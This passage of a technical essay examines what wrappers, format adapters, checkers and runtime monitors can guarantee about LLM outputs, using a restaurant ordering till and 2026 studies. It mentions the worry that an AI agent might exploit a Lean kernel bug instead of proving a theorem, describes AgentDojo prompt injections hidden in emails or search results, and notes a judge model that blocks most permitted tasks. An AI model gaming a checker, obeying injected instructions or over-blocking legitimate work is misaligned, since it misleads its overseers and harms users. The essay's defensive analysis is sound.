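Since Z* is at most 1, the constraint never lowers the probability of the correct reply. Suppose the model writes the correct reply with probability 0.6 and opens with a forbidden word of small talk with probability 0.2. If it puts no other probability on forbidden tokens along the correct reply, Z* is 0.8 and the probability of the correct reply rises to 0.75. If the model never strays from the format, Z* is 1 and the probability doesn't change. If the model gives the correct reply probability 0, it stays at 0. The theorem's guarantee depends on the probability M already gives the correct reply, so it provides no positive lower bound that holds for every M.

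The "for every model" proof also holds when M is the network and the constrained sampler together. If the network puts all its probability on the well-formed text t(f(*u*)), the grammar doesn't change its output, so the composite can still be any function into R. Nguyen and colleagues obtain perfect accuracy only with what they call an oracle constraint, which permits nothing except good reasoning and the correct answer. Writing that constraint for each order would require already knowing the answer, which would make the model unnecessary.

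Validity constraints, such as the type or length of an answer, fall between these extremes. They gave the most consistent gains in the experiments. On a task that asks for the last letters of several names, format and validity constraints together raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8% to 89.9% with the same reasoning, but about one answer in ten was still wrong. A wrapper that works out a separate constraint from each request uses *u*, so the second assumption of the proof no longer holds.

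Researchers disagree about whether constraints can also do harm. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema may leave a small model (under three billion parameters) no room to work out its answer, and describes the worrying case as "wrong answer, valid schema". Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the reported losses to differences in prompts and output formats. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof above holds the prompt, format and reasoning fixed and so does not cover a schema that cuts the reasoning short.

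### Refusing or hiding part of the input

A wrapper can also answer some utterances without calling the model. Suppose it returns `needs_clarification` whenever an utterance contains "dairy" or "allergy". Then it certifies, for every M, that the till never automatically charges a customer who uses either word, which protects the customer who wanted no dairy. If two of the ten utterances contain either word, the model can produce only 3⁸ = 6,561 behaviours instead of 59,049.

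The filter adds no constraint on the model's output for the remaining eight utterances. A customer who writes "lactose" still reaches the model, while one who asks for extra dairy cream has to answer an unnecessary question. The guarantee covers exactly the cases that the developers decided by hand, and extending the list to every utterance would amount to rewriting the old rules. If the filter raises an error instead of returning a permitted status, it also breaks the precondition rule, because the old component accepted the utterances that the filter now rejects.

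Alternatively, the wrapper may remove information from the request, so that `pre` is no longer injective. If it deletes the customer's name, for example, two orders that differ only in the name produce the same prompt, and a model without memory must treat them alike. The wrapper certifies this without knowing anything else about the model.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a much more general result of this kind. In their programming language for agents, every value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and the labels follow the values through every step of a computation. The theory treats the model as an oracle, a source of replies whose workings it does not specify. They prove that secret data cannot affect the distribution of results that an outsider sees, except for whether the program finishes. The proof covers all programs in the language,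 including agents that write and run their own code, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

Ordinary wrappers can easily fail to meet this standard. Garby and colleagues describe an earlier defence, CaMeL, that tracked secrets carefully but did not track the plain retry loop it ran inside. Whether an attempt failed could depend on a secret, so an attacker who kept triggering retries could learn the secret one bit at a time.

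Hiding information from a model certifies that its reply doesn't depend on that information, but this seldom makes the reply correct. If the wrapper deleted "No dairy for me" from the order, no model could tell this customer from one who wants cheese sauce on the fries. The two customers need different replies, so the wrapped model would be wrong for at least one of them.

### What is it worth to remove parse failures?

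A format adapter may make the composite more useful even if it certifies nothing about the model. The till cannot use a reply it cannot parse, even if the model interpreted the order correctly. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores structure and content separately for this reason, and treats a valid schema as necessary but not sufficient.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how enforcing a schema affects the validity and correctness of tool calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The Llama and Mistral models produced valid calls every time without it, and enforcing it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points, as the formula above predicts for Z* = 1. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and the share of correct calls by 5.5.

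The second figure is a gain, but the difference between the two means that, on balance, about ten calls in a hundred went from unparseable to well-formed and wrong. For some callers that is worse, because the till can call a member of staff when the parser throws an exception, but a well-formed wrong order goes straight to the kitchen.

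## How often do well-formed replies turn out to be wrong?

The proof above covers every possible model, so it holds whatever a particular model's error rate is. But a restaurant installs one particular model, and its customers need to know how often that model sends the kitchen an order that is well-formed but wrong. Several studies from 2026 measured this or something close to it.

### Three hundred restaurant orders

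Li tested models on 300 invented restaurant orders, 30 of each of ten kinds, and compared each reply with an answer key. Some orders are plain, some apply a change to only one of two items, and others ask for something the restaurant doesn't sell or conflict with an allergy or diet. Four models with downloadable weights answered every order twice, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider also enforcing it.

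A reply counts as correct only if its status, its items and its record of the customer's allergies and diet all match the key exactly. Li also counted unsafe acceptances, in which the model accepts an order that conflicts with an allergy or diet, or that includes something not on the menu. In each cell below, the first percentage is for the prompt alone and the second is for the enforced schema:

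| Model | Valid under the schema | Correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 / 100 | 83.0 / 81.3 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 / 100 | 31.7 / 36.0 | 13.3 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 / 100 | 31.3 / 30.7 | 15.0 / 14.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7 / 100 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 45.0 / 41.7 |

With the schema enforced, all 1,200 replies were valid. GPT-OSS still got 56 of its 300 orders wrong and Gemma got 294 wrong, so the format check gave the same result for a fairly good model and one that was almost always wrong.

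Both modes answered the same orders, so Li compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the orders that one mode got right and the other got wrong. Correctness did not differ significantly for GPT-OSS (p = 0.46) or Qwen (p = 0.80). Llama's gain of 4.3 points could be chance (p = 0.12). Gemma gained 2 points, which is probably not due to chance (p = 0.03), but the model still failed on 98% of orders. Enforcing the schema most clearly reduced unsafe acceptances by the two smallest models, by 5.0 points for Llama (p = 0.001) and 3.3 points for Gemma (p = 0.013).

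Llama's small overall gain combines larger changes in both directions. With the schema enforced, its score rose from 20% to 63% on orders such as "no onions", but fell from 53% to 37% on plain orders and from 97% to 77% on orders that conflict with a diet. These figures are rough because there were only 30 orders of each kind.

Most of GPT-OSS's errors were mild. With the schema enforced, it chose the right status for all but four orders, but it was fully correct on only 11 of the 30 orders that conflict with a diet. In most of the other 19, it must have declined the order properly but made a mistake elsewhere, such as in its record of the customer's diet. That mistake wouldn't affect a till that only checks whether to charge the customer, but it would affect a service that reuses the record for the next order.

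These rates do not predict how often a real restaurant would get orders wrong today. The orders are synthetic single messages, the menu is small, and Li used one prompt and one provider. All four models are also much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

### Wrong values in valid JSON

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, and had to fill in the schema from the text. The largest part of the benchmark has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia paragraphs. On these, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's replies complied with the schema, but 17.5% of the values were wrong, and fewer than half of the replies fully matched the expected answer.

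Sixteen of the models complied with the schema more than 97% of the time, and between 17% and 25% of their values were wrong. The paper gives this range as 17% to 31%, but the 31% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which complied only 85.8% of the time. Singh and colleagues count every value in a non-compliant reply as wrong, so part of that 31% comes from non-compliance.

The scoring is also strict about values. "USA" is wrong if the answer key has "United States", and so is a list with the right entries in a different order. One of the paper's example schemas requires a free-text field called `reasoning`, where two good answers would rarely match word for word. A second score gives partial credit for shared words, which raises GPT-5.4 from 82.5% to 88.7%. But partial credit can be too generous. In one record, a product's target market is "15 to 35 years", and a model's wrong answer of "25 to 35" gets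 more than half the credit under the paper's formula. The true error rate for GPT-5.4 is therefore hard to determine, though it is clearly far above the 0.03% of replies that broke the schema.

Results were much worse on 115 meeting transcripts, where the best model got 23.7% of values right. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because omitting one entry near the start of a list shifts all the later ones, which then count as wrong. Singh and colleagues used these transcripts to test whether enforcing the schema helps. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, enforcement raised compliance from 86.0% to 95.6% and correct values from 23.7% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.4, both figures fell slightly.

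The benchmark has other weaknesses. The answer key may contain errors for about 3% of the Wikipedia records. The company behind the benchmark also entered its own model, which came fifth on the Wikipedia records. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use.

### Malformed replies that are not wrong

A reply can also break the schema without being wrong. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) studied programs that state the schema only in the prompt, check the reply with Pydantic (a Python library for validating data) and retry up to three times with the error message. Over 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of replies that failed the check ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

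Verma did not check whether the replies' content was correct, so the study does not show how many of the 2,871 valid replies were right. Some of the failures had little to do with content. The schema required identifiers to begin with a letter, and a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue` for an entity whose name was a street address. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 times, 18 of them because a text was slightly too long. When Verma checked the same stored replies against a schema with higher limits, all 18 passed.

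Markdown fences caused 681 of the 1,126 failures. Tzolov's remedy of discarding everything outside the fence would have rescued only 48% of these, because the rest also broke another rule, usually a length limit. The retry message reported only that the JSON was unreadable, so the model received the length error one or two attempts later. Haiku put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts. Retries produced a valid reply for 451 of them, and the other 24 ended with a text that was too long. A model that shortens a text to pass the length check may also leave out something the caller needed, which the check cannot detect.

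### Would the program notice?

To find out whether programs would catch a bad reply, Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites, places in the code where a program calls a model, in the 40 open-source agent systems they studied. Of the outputs at these sites, 48% determine what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those never reach a person. The restaurant's till also acts on the model's reply without a person in between.

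To find out what a program fails to check, one first has to know what it should check. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook what it omits. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents, each of which saw only part of the material:

1. The first agent read the call site in its context and described what the call is for, without copying the existing prompt rules or checks.
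2. The second saw only this description and derived an expected contract from it. It could include a constraint only if it could give a case that goes wrong without it, if the constraint rejected no legitimate reply, and if the other constraints did not already imply it.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program implements.
4. The fourth compared the two contracts.

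For the ordering service, the first agent might write that the call turns a sentence into an order the kitchen can prepare for that customer. The second could then derive the rule that no accepted item may conflict with a stated diet, and give the fries and cheese sauce as an example that breaks it. The third would find a schema check, and the fourth would report a gap. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the agents' work at every step and made 17,428 judgments.

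Each constraint also has one of three levels of assurance. It can be prompt-only or code-checked, as described in the previous section, or capability-bound, which means the model has no way to violate it. If the restaurant doesn't want the model to issue refunds, it can say so in the prompt, reject any reply that contains a refund, or give the model no refund operation.

At 82% of the call sites, code checks something both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 sites that could be judged (5.3%) meet their whole expected contract. This figure is low partly because a site must meet every constraint to count. The programs meet 37% of the expected constraints, and a typical contract has four. If the constraints were independent, a site would meet all four with probability 0.37⁴, or about 2%. The share of its contract that the median site meets is a fairer measure, but it is still low,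 at one third.

The gaps are most common after the call, where programs fail to meet 72% of the expected constraints. Most of the code that developers write to handle replies deals with their form. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors and retries, compared with 114 that check a value against a permitted list or range. For example, one trading program requests at most eight indicators with exact names but checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

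An expected contract is a judgement about what a program needs, and other analysts might include different constraints. Many of the gaps are also harmless. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 by hand and found 290 through which a bad value could cause a security problem. The other 1,407 may not all be safe to ignore, because the count of 290 excludes gaps whose only effect is a failed run or a poor answer. A gap that let through a wrong but ordinary meal would probably be excluded.

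Enforcing the missing constraint would remove or reduce the problem for 114 of the 290 gaps. These 114 gaps came from 60 separate faults, 38 of which occurred in tests. Weng and colleagues wrote the smallest repair that would enforce each missing constraint. All 38 repairs, which ranged from 1 to 366 lines of code, stopped the original failure, and 23 removed the fault completely.

The other 15 were only partial. Some faults require a judgement about meaning, which a pattern in code cannot provide. Others depend on a sandbox (a confined area for running code) that has no hard boundary, or need infrastructure that a repair to the program cannot add. In three cases, what remained was outside the constraint or was a risk accepted by design. The first obstacle applies to the restaurant, where someone or something has to judge whether a list of items matches a sentence.

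### A new model behind the same interface

Replacing one model with another often requires changing only the model's name in the call. Developers often have to make this change because providers retire old models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of these late changes as repairs to a failing product, and most of the rest as planned changes with no mention of a failure.

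Few developers seem to test the replacement. In 93% of cases they simply renamed the model in place, and only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mention an evaluation or a regression suite (tests that check whether what used to work still does).

Sometimes the new model does not fit the old interface. Kim found replacements that reject a parameter the old model accepted, such as a temperature setting. This breaks Liskov and Wing's signature rule, which requires a replacement to accept every argument its predecessor did. The caller at least gets an error in that case, but in about 8% of the migrations that reviewers confirmed, the surrounding code had hidden the failure. One application's breed identification "always returned 'Golden Retriever'" because the code caught the error from the retired model and substituted a fixed answer, which was presumably well-formed.

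Even if the interface fits, the replacement may do the job worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model the same 900 test items and changed only the model's name in the request. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, they ran every item 50 times per model. They called an item reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the models' labels at random, the procedure found no reliable changes.

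| Replacement | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 → 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

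GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, and yet it was reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the items. To see why this counts as a failed substitution, let p_old(*u*) and p_new(*u*) be the probabilities that the old and the new model answer the input *u* correctly. A replacement that is never worse has to satisfy

```
p_new(u) ≥ p_old(u)   for every u
```

whereas a higher average only shows that the gains outweigh the losses. Even this condition is weaker than the postcondition rule, which would require a correct answer every time.

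A drop in correctness is a real loss, unlike a change in which element a bag returns, because the caller wanted correct answers from both models. Strictly, callers had no right to rely on the old model's success rate on a particular question, since these models have no specification that guarantees it.

Part of the loss from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol came from formatting. The instruction test has a strict score and a loose score that allows superficial differences in formatting. The strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. A format adapter that corrected those differences could have prevented almost all of the average decline on that test, but it could not have fixed the new model's wrong answers to mathematics items.

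Running each item only once doesn't detect these changes reliably. Xu and Wu drew one run per item at random and compared the models in all three possible replacements, including the direct step from GPT-5.4 to Sol. In 175 cases the answer went from correct to incorrect, but only 87 of these were on items that had reliably become worse. The single runs missed another 115 reliable losses. The percentages in the table cover only one company's models, and they are probably higher than in everyday use because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models neither always succeed nor always fail.

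*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. It found that the losses from switching to a newer version depended heavily on the prompt. One of two existing prompts led to much higher losses than the other in nearly all six model families. The wrapper sets the prompt, so the same replacement may be fairly safe in one wrapper and harmful in another.

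If the old model is still available, a developer could keep using it for the inputs that the new one handles worse, but these inputs are hard to identify in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer. Low confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code.

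### Changes under the same name

A provider can also replace the component without the developer editing anything. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became unusually agreeable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the update within four days and that the model's name stayed the same throughout. Other changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

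Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months to find out how common such changes are. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They flagged a change only when these probabilities shifted far more than their usual day-to-day variation. They found 37 changes, or a little less than one per service per year. None were in OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two providers declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

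A shift in probabilities doesn't prove that the answers got worse. One of the 37 changes seems to have affected only how the service displayed its tokens. The same caution applies to a larger dataset from OpenAI's service, for which Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of a field that OpenAI says identifies the configuration behind each reply. Over two months in 2026, each model name with a fixed date, which developers use to avoid changes, returned between 37 and 163 different values. The configuration includes hardware and serving software, so many of these differences may not affect the answers. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the field took 129 values, whereas the hourly monitoring had found no change in that version during the second half of 2025.

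The company that hosts a model can also affect how stable its outputs are. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of the same model at several hosts and found substantial differences in stability, both between hosts and within a single host.

A developer who runs only a few tests may be unable to tell a changed model from an unlucky reply. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of Claude models, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider's infrastructure had silently changed. That is possible, but a model that samples its replies can also give different results without any change.

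## What can a wrapper certify if it also checks the replies?

A wrapper that tests every reply can give a guarantee that still holds after a provider silently changes the model. The proof about format adapters assumed that `post` receives only the model's text. Suppose instead that `post` also receives the utterance *u*, and let K(*u*, *r*) be a condition that a program can decide. The wrapper parses the model's text into a reply *r* and then returns

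```
C(u) =  r           if K(u, r) holds
        a refusal   otherwise
```

The wrapper also refuses if the text is malformed or never arrives. The composite's reply then either satisfies K or is a refusal for every utterance and every model, because the wrapper returns nothing else. This holds even if the model samples its answers, remembers earlier customers or changes overnight. The wrapper can retry a few times before it refuses, which may reduce the number of refusals without weakening the guarantee.

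The guarantee applies to the wrapper and the model together. A model that gives every customer fries with cheese sauce is no better inside this wrapper than outside it, and a developer who moves the model to a program without the check loses the guarantee.

If K implies the restaurant's postcondition Q, every reply that isn't a refusal is correct. Usually K covers only the part of Q that a program can decide. Some of Weng and colleagues' repairs to call sites were partial for the same reason.

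### An allergen check with tick boxes

Suppose the till asks customers to tick their allergens before they type an order, and passes the ticked set *a* to the wrapper. The restaurant also keeps a table of the allergens in each product and each addition. The wrapper can then test

```
K(a, r):  the status in r is not accepted, or
          for every item x in r and every addition y to x,
          allergens(x) and allergens(y) contain nothing from a
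```

If a customer ticks milk as an allergen and the model returns fries with cheese sauce, the wrapper finds milk listed for cheese sauce in the allergen table. It blocks the order before the till charges anyone, and would do so whichever model returned it.

The model might also write an addition that is missing from the table, such as "béchamel". If the lookup returns an empty set for unknown names, the wrapper won't detect the milk. The method for writing AI agent contracts in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) rules this out. A failed lookup must never become a default such as "none", and the contract must state when an empty result counts as a real negative. The wrapper should therefore refuse any addition that isn't in the table. Similarly, a customer who ticks no boxes may have no allergies or may have skipped the question, so the form needs an extra box for "none of these".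 Song reports no controlled experiment, but the need to distinguish a missing answer from a negative one doesn't depend on experimental evidence.

The check ignores requests to remove ingredients, so it rejects an order for a burger without cheese from someone who avoids milk, even if the rest of the burger is safe. A version that took removals into account would accept more orders, but its guarantee would depend on the kitchen leaving those ingredients out.

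Even the strict version relies on a correct table, correctly ticked boxes and a kitchen that prepares what the order lists. None of these assumptions is about the model. The check also covers only allergens, so a milk-free salad passes even if the customer asked for fries.

### What a refusal costs

The old ordering rules listed no exceptions, so under Liskov and Wing's exception rule, a wrapper that refuses an order by throwing an exception isn't a valid replacement. It could return one of the existing statuses instead, but that may break the postcondition, Q. Suppose a customer who ticked milk orders plain fries, the model adds cheese sauce, and the wrapper blocks the order. Q allows a status other than `accepted` only when the order cannot go ahead, and the customer's order for plain fries could have gone ahead.

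Listing an exception in the old specification isn't always enough either. In Liskov and Wing's variant of the bag's `get`, the specification lists `empty` but allows it only when the bag has no elements. A subtype that signalled `empty` on a full bag would obey the exception rule and break the postcondition rule. The old specification must therefore permit a refusal wherever the wrapper may need one:

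```
Q'(u, r)  =  Q(u, r), or r is a refusal
```

If the restaurant's contract was Q, the developers have to change the caller as well, for example so that the till calls a member of staff after a refusal. The tick boxes also require a change to the caller, because they add an argument to the call, which breaks the signature rule.

A wrapper can also satisfy Q' without being useful, by refusing every order. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), use two requirements to exclude such a wrapper. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys it. Refusing everything is sound but not transparent. The allergen check is also sound, but it isn't transparent for a burger without cheese.

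A transparent wrapper can still be useless if the model is bad enough. If the model adds cheese sauce to every order, the wrapper has to refuse every customer who ticked milk. Developers can establish soundness and transparency from the wrapper's code, but the share of orders that go through depends on the model.

### Which properties can a monitor enforce?

Many wrapped models are agents that take a series of actions, and the wrapper has to decide on each action before it knows what comes next. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses what a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and halting it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so whether a run is acceptable must not depend on other runs. It cannot observe later steps, so it has to stop a run that has become unacceptable even if a later step would have made the run acceptable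 again. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that only safety properties meet these conditions.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file:

```
nothing read -- any step except a file read --> nothing read
nothing read -- file read                   --> file read
file read    -- any step except a send      --> file read
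```

The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send. Several such monitors can run side by side to enforce all their policies.

A wrapper cannot check from a single run whether a reply depends on the customer's name, because the run does not show what the reply would have been under another name. The wrapper therefore has to enforce a rule against such dependence by deleting the name from the prompt.

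Schneider's example from electronic commerce resembles the restaurant example. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may stop acting altogether. "Payment guarantees service" is a liveness property. A wrapper faces the same limit with "every order eventually gets a correct reply". It can block every wrong reply, but blocking alone cannot guarantee that a correct one ever arrives.

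Monitors that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property either. For example, they cannot enforce the safety property "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing after the program halts. A wrapper's timeout works because the wrapper sends its own error message, which a monitor that can only halt the program cannot do. Walker, Bauer and Ligatti (2003), in *Edit Automata*, defined monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones.

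Ligatti and colleagues proved in 2005 that this extra power lets a monitor enforce some properties that are not safety properties. The monitor holds back a program's actions while the run is unacceptable, and releases them together once the run becomes acceptable. Suppose the agent itself charges customers and sends orders to the kitchen, and the restaurant requires every charge to be followed by an order. The wrapper can hold a charge until the agent has also sent the order. If the agent never sends it, the customer is not charged. A halting monitor would have to allow or forbid the charge at once.

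This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments do. A program must also be able to decide whether a finite run is acceptable, and the empty run, in which nothing happens, must be acceptable. Handling a single order is a finite run, and every property is a renewal property when all runs are finite. For a single order, only the other two conditions remain, and they correspond to K being decidable and the caller permitting refusals.

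However, a monitor cannot postpone some actions. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the answer before it can continue. The monitor cannot postpone the email until it has seen what the program does with the answer. An agent that asks the customer a question poses the same problem.

The method can also fail when tasks overlap. Suppose a program must eventually close every resource it opens, and it always opens a new one before closing the previous one. The run may meet this requirement, but some resource is open at every moment after the start, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can release the actions. Similarly, a busy restaurant may always have an order that a customer has paid for but the kitchen hasn't received. If the relative timing of different customers' orders doesn't matter, the wrapper can avoid this problem by treating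 each order as a separate run.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Checking a reply is most useful when it takes much less work than finding the answer. If a program could decide Q for restaurant orders, it could probably try the likely orders from a seven-product menu until one passed, so the restaurant would hardly need a model.

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined program checkers for tasks in which checking an answer is easier than computing it. A checker receives an untrusted program P and an input x, and it may also call P on other inputs. If P is correct on all inputs, the checker must accept with high probability. If P's answer on x is wrong, it must reject with high probability. Acceptance is therefore evidence only that the answer on x is correct, and P may still be wrong on other inputs.

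One can check a sorting program, for example, by testing that its output is in ascending order and contains the same elements as the input. A format adapter could do the first test, but the second needs the input from the request. One can check whether a matrix C is the product of A and B by picking a random vector v of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. A wrong C passes this test with probability at most 1/2, so it passes twenty independent rounds with probability less than one in a million. Each round takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices.

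A proof checker is the strongest case of a checking wrapper. The request is a mathematical statement in a formal language, the reply is a formal proof, and the checker tests whether every step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, the statement follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Refusal is also acceptable, since nobody expects a prover to prove every statement.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, gave this method its most prominent use in November 2026. The number theorist Levent Alpöge proved it while working with Anthropic's model Claude. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports, Alpöge released the proof as code for the proof assistant Lean, without a paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*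 (2026), the code has 17 million lines, and the communities certified it a day after its release. Nobody could have read it all in that time. They established four things instead:

- The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- A separate file contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
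- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The export is inert, so malicious code in the source could not interfere with them.

Proof checkers can have bugs, so they need checking too. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a brief spike in the number found in Lean's kernel (the small program that checks its proofs) and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Lean's developers encouraged more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one, `con-leche`, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. `con-leche` was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's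 proof.

None of these checkers can tell whether a formal statement is the one people meant. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the reader still has to find out what the statement means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) applies this to the 722 AI-written papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the post counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could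 have wrongly concluded that it proved the paper's main theorem.

A written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, even if the system changed the argument. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the certificate doesn't cover the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

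The restaurant has this difficulty with every order. The model's whole job is to translate a customer's sentence into an order, and there is no formal statement of the request to check the order against. Number theorists could agree on one formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and keep it in a library, but each customer types a new sentence.

A wrapper can certify more when the model writes software. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a policy. A checker verifies the proof before the program runs, so the program needs no monitor for that policy. A wrapper could require such a proof from a model. The certificate would cover every run of that program, but not the next program the model writes.

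### Contracts for agents

For most work that companies give to agents, there is no proof to check, but the rules about which action may follow which are often precise. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that uses contracts to enforce such rules on an agent's tool calls. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. Both are formulas about finite sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". ContrAgent turns each formula into a finite automaton that reads the calls one by one.

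In one example, the contract has no assumption. Its guarantee requires an approval, forbids any refund before that approval and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has obtained approval and proposes a $50 refund, no continuation of the run could satisfy the guarantee. ContrAgent therefore blocks the call before the refund is made and sends the model an explanation so that it can try something else.

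Xiao and colleagues compared this with other methods on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. They ran 40 tasks in each area with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were correctly blocked:

| Method | Success | Safety |
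|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judging model was as safe as ContrAgent, but it made the agent fail three quarters of the permitted tasks, mostly by blocking too much. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's safety fell from 94% to 45%. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, but its success rate fell from 90% to 68%. This is what one would expect if safety depends on the wrapper and task success depends on the model.

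ContrAgent can enforce only the rules that somebody has written. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure, the contracts caught 75.1%. The most influential observation was whether the requested action had succeeded, and correcting every error in it raised the share caught only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts.

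They also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a search result that the agent reads. Across 22 models, the contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent told the user, which a monitor of tool calls cannot prevent. The contracts also used the benchmark's description of each task to determine which recipients were legitimate, and a company would have to get that information from somewhere else.

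A contract may also require an action, such as sending a confirmation after every refund. ContrAgent can remind the model to take the required action and records a failure if the session ends without that action, but cannot make the model take it.

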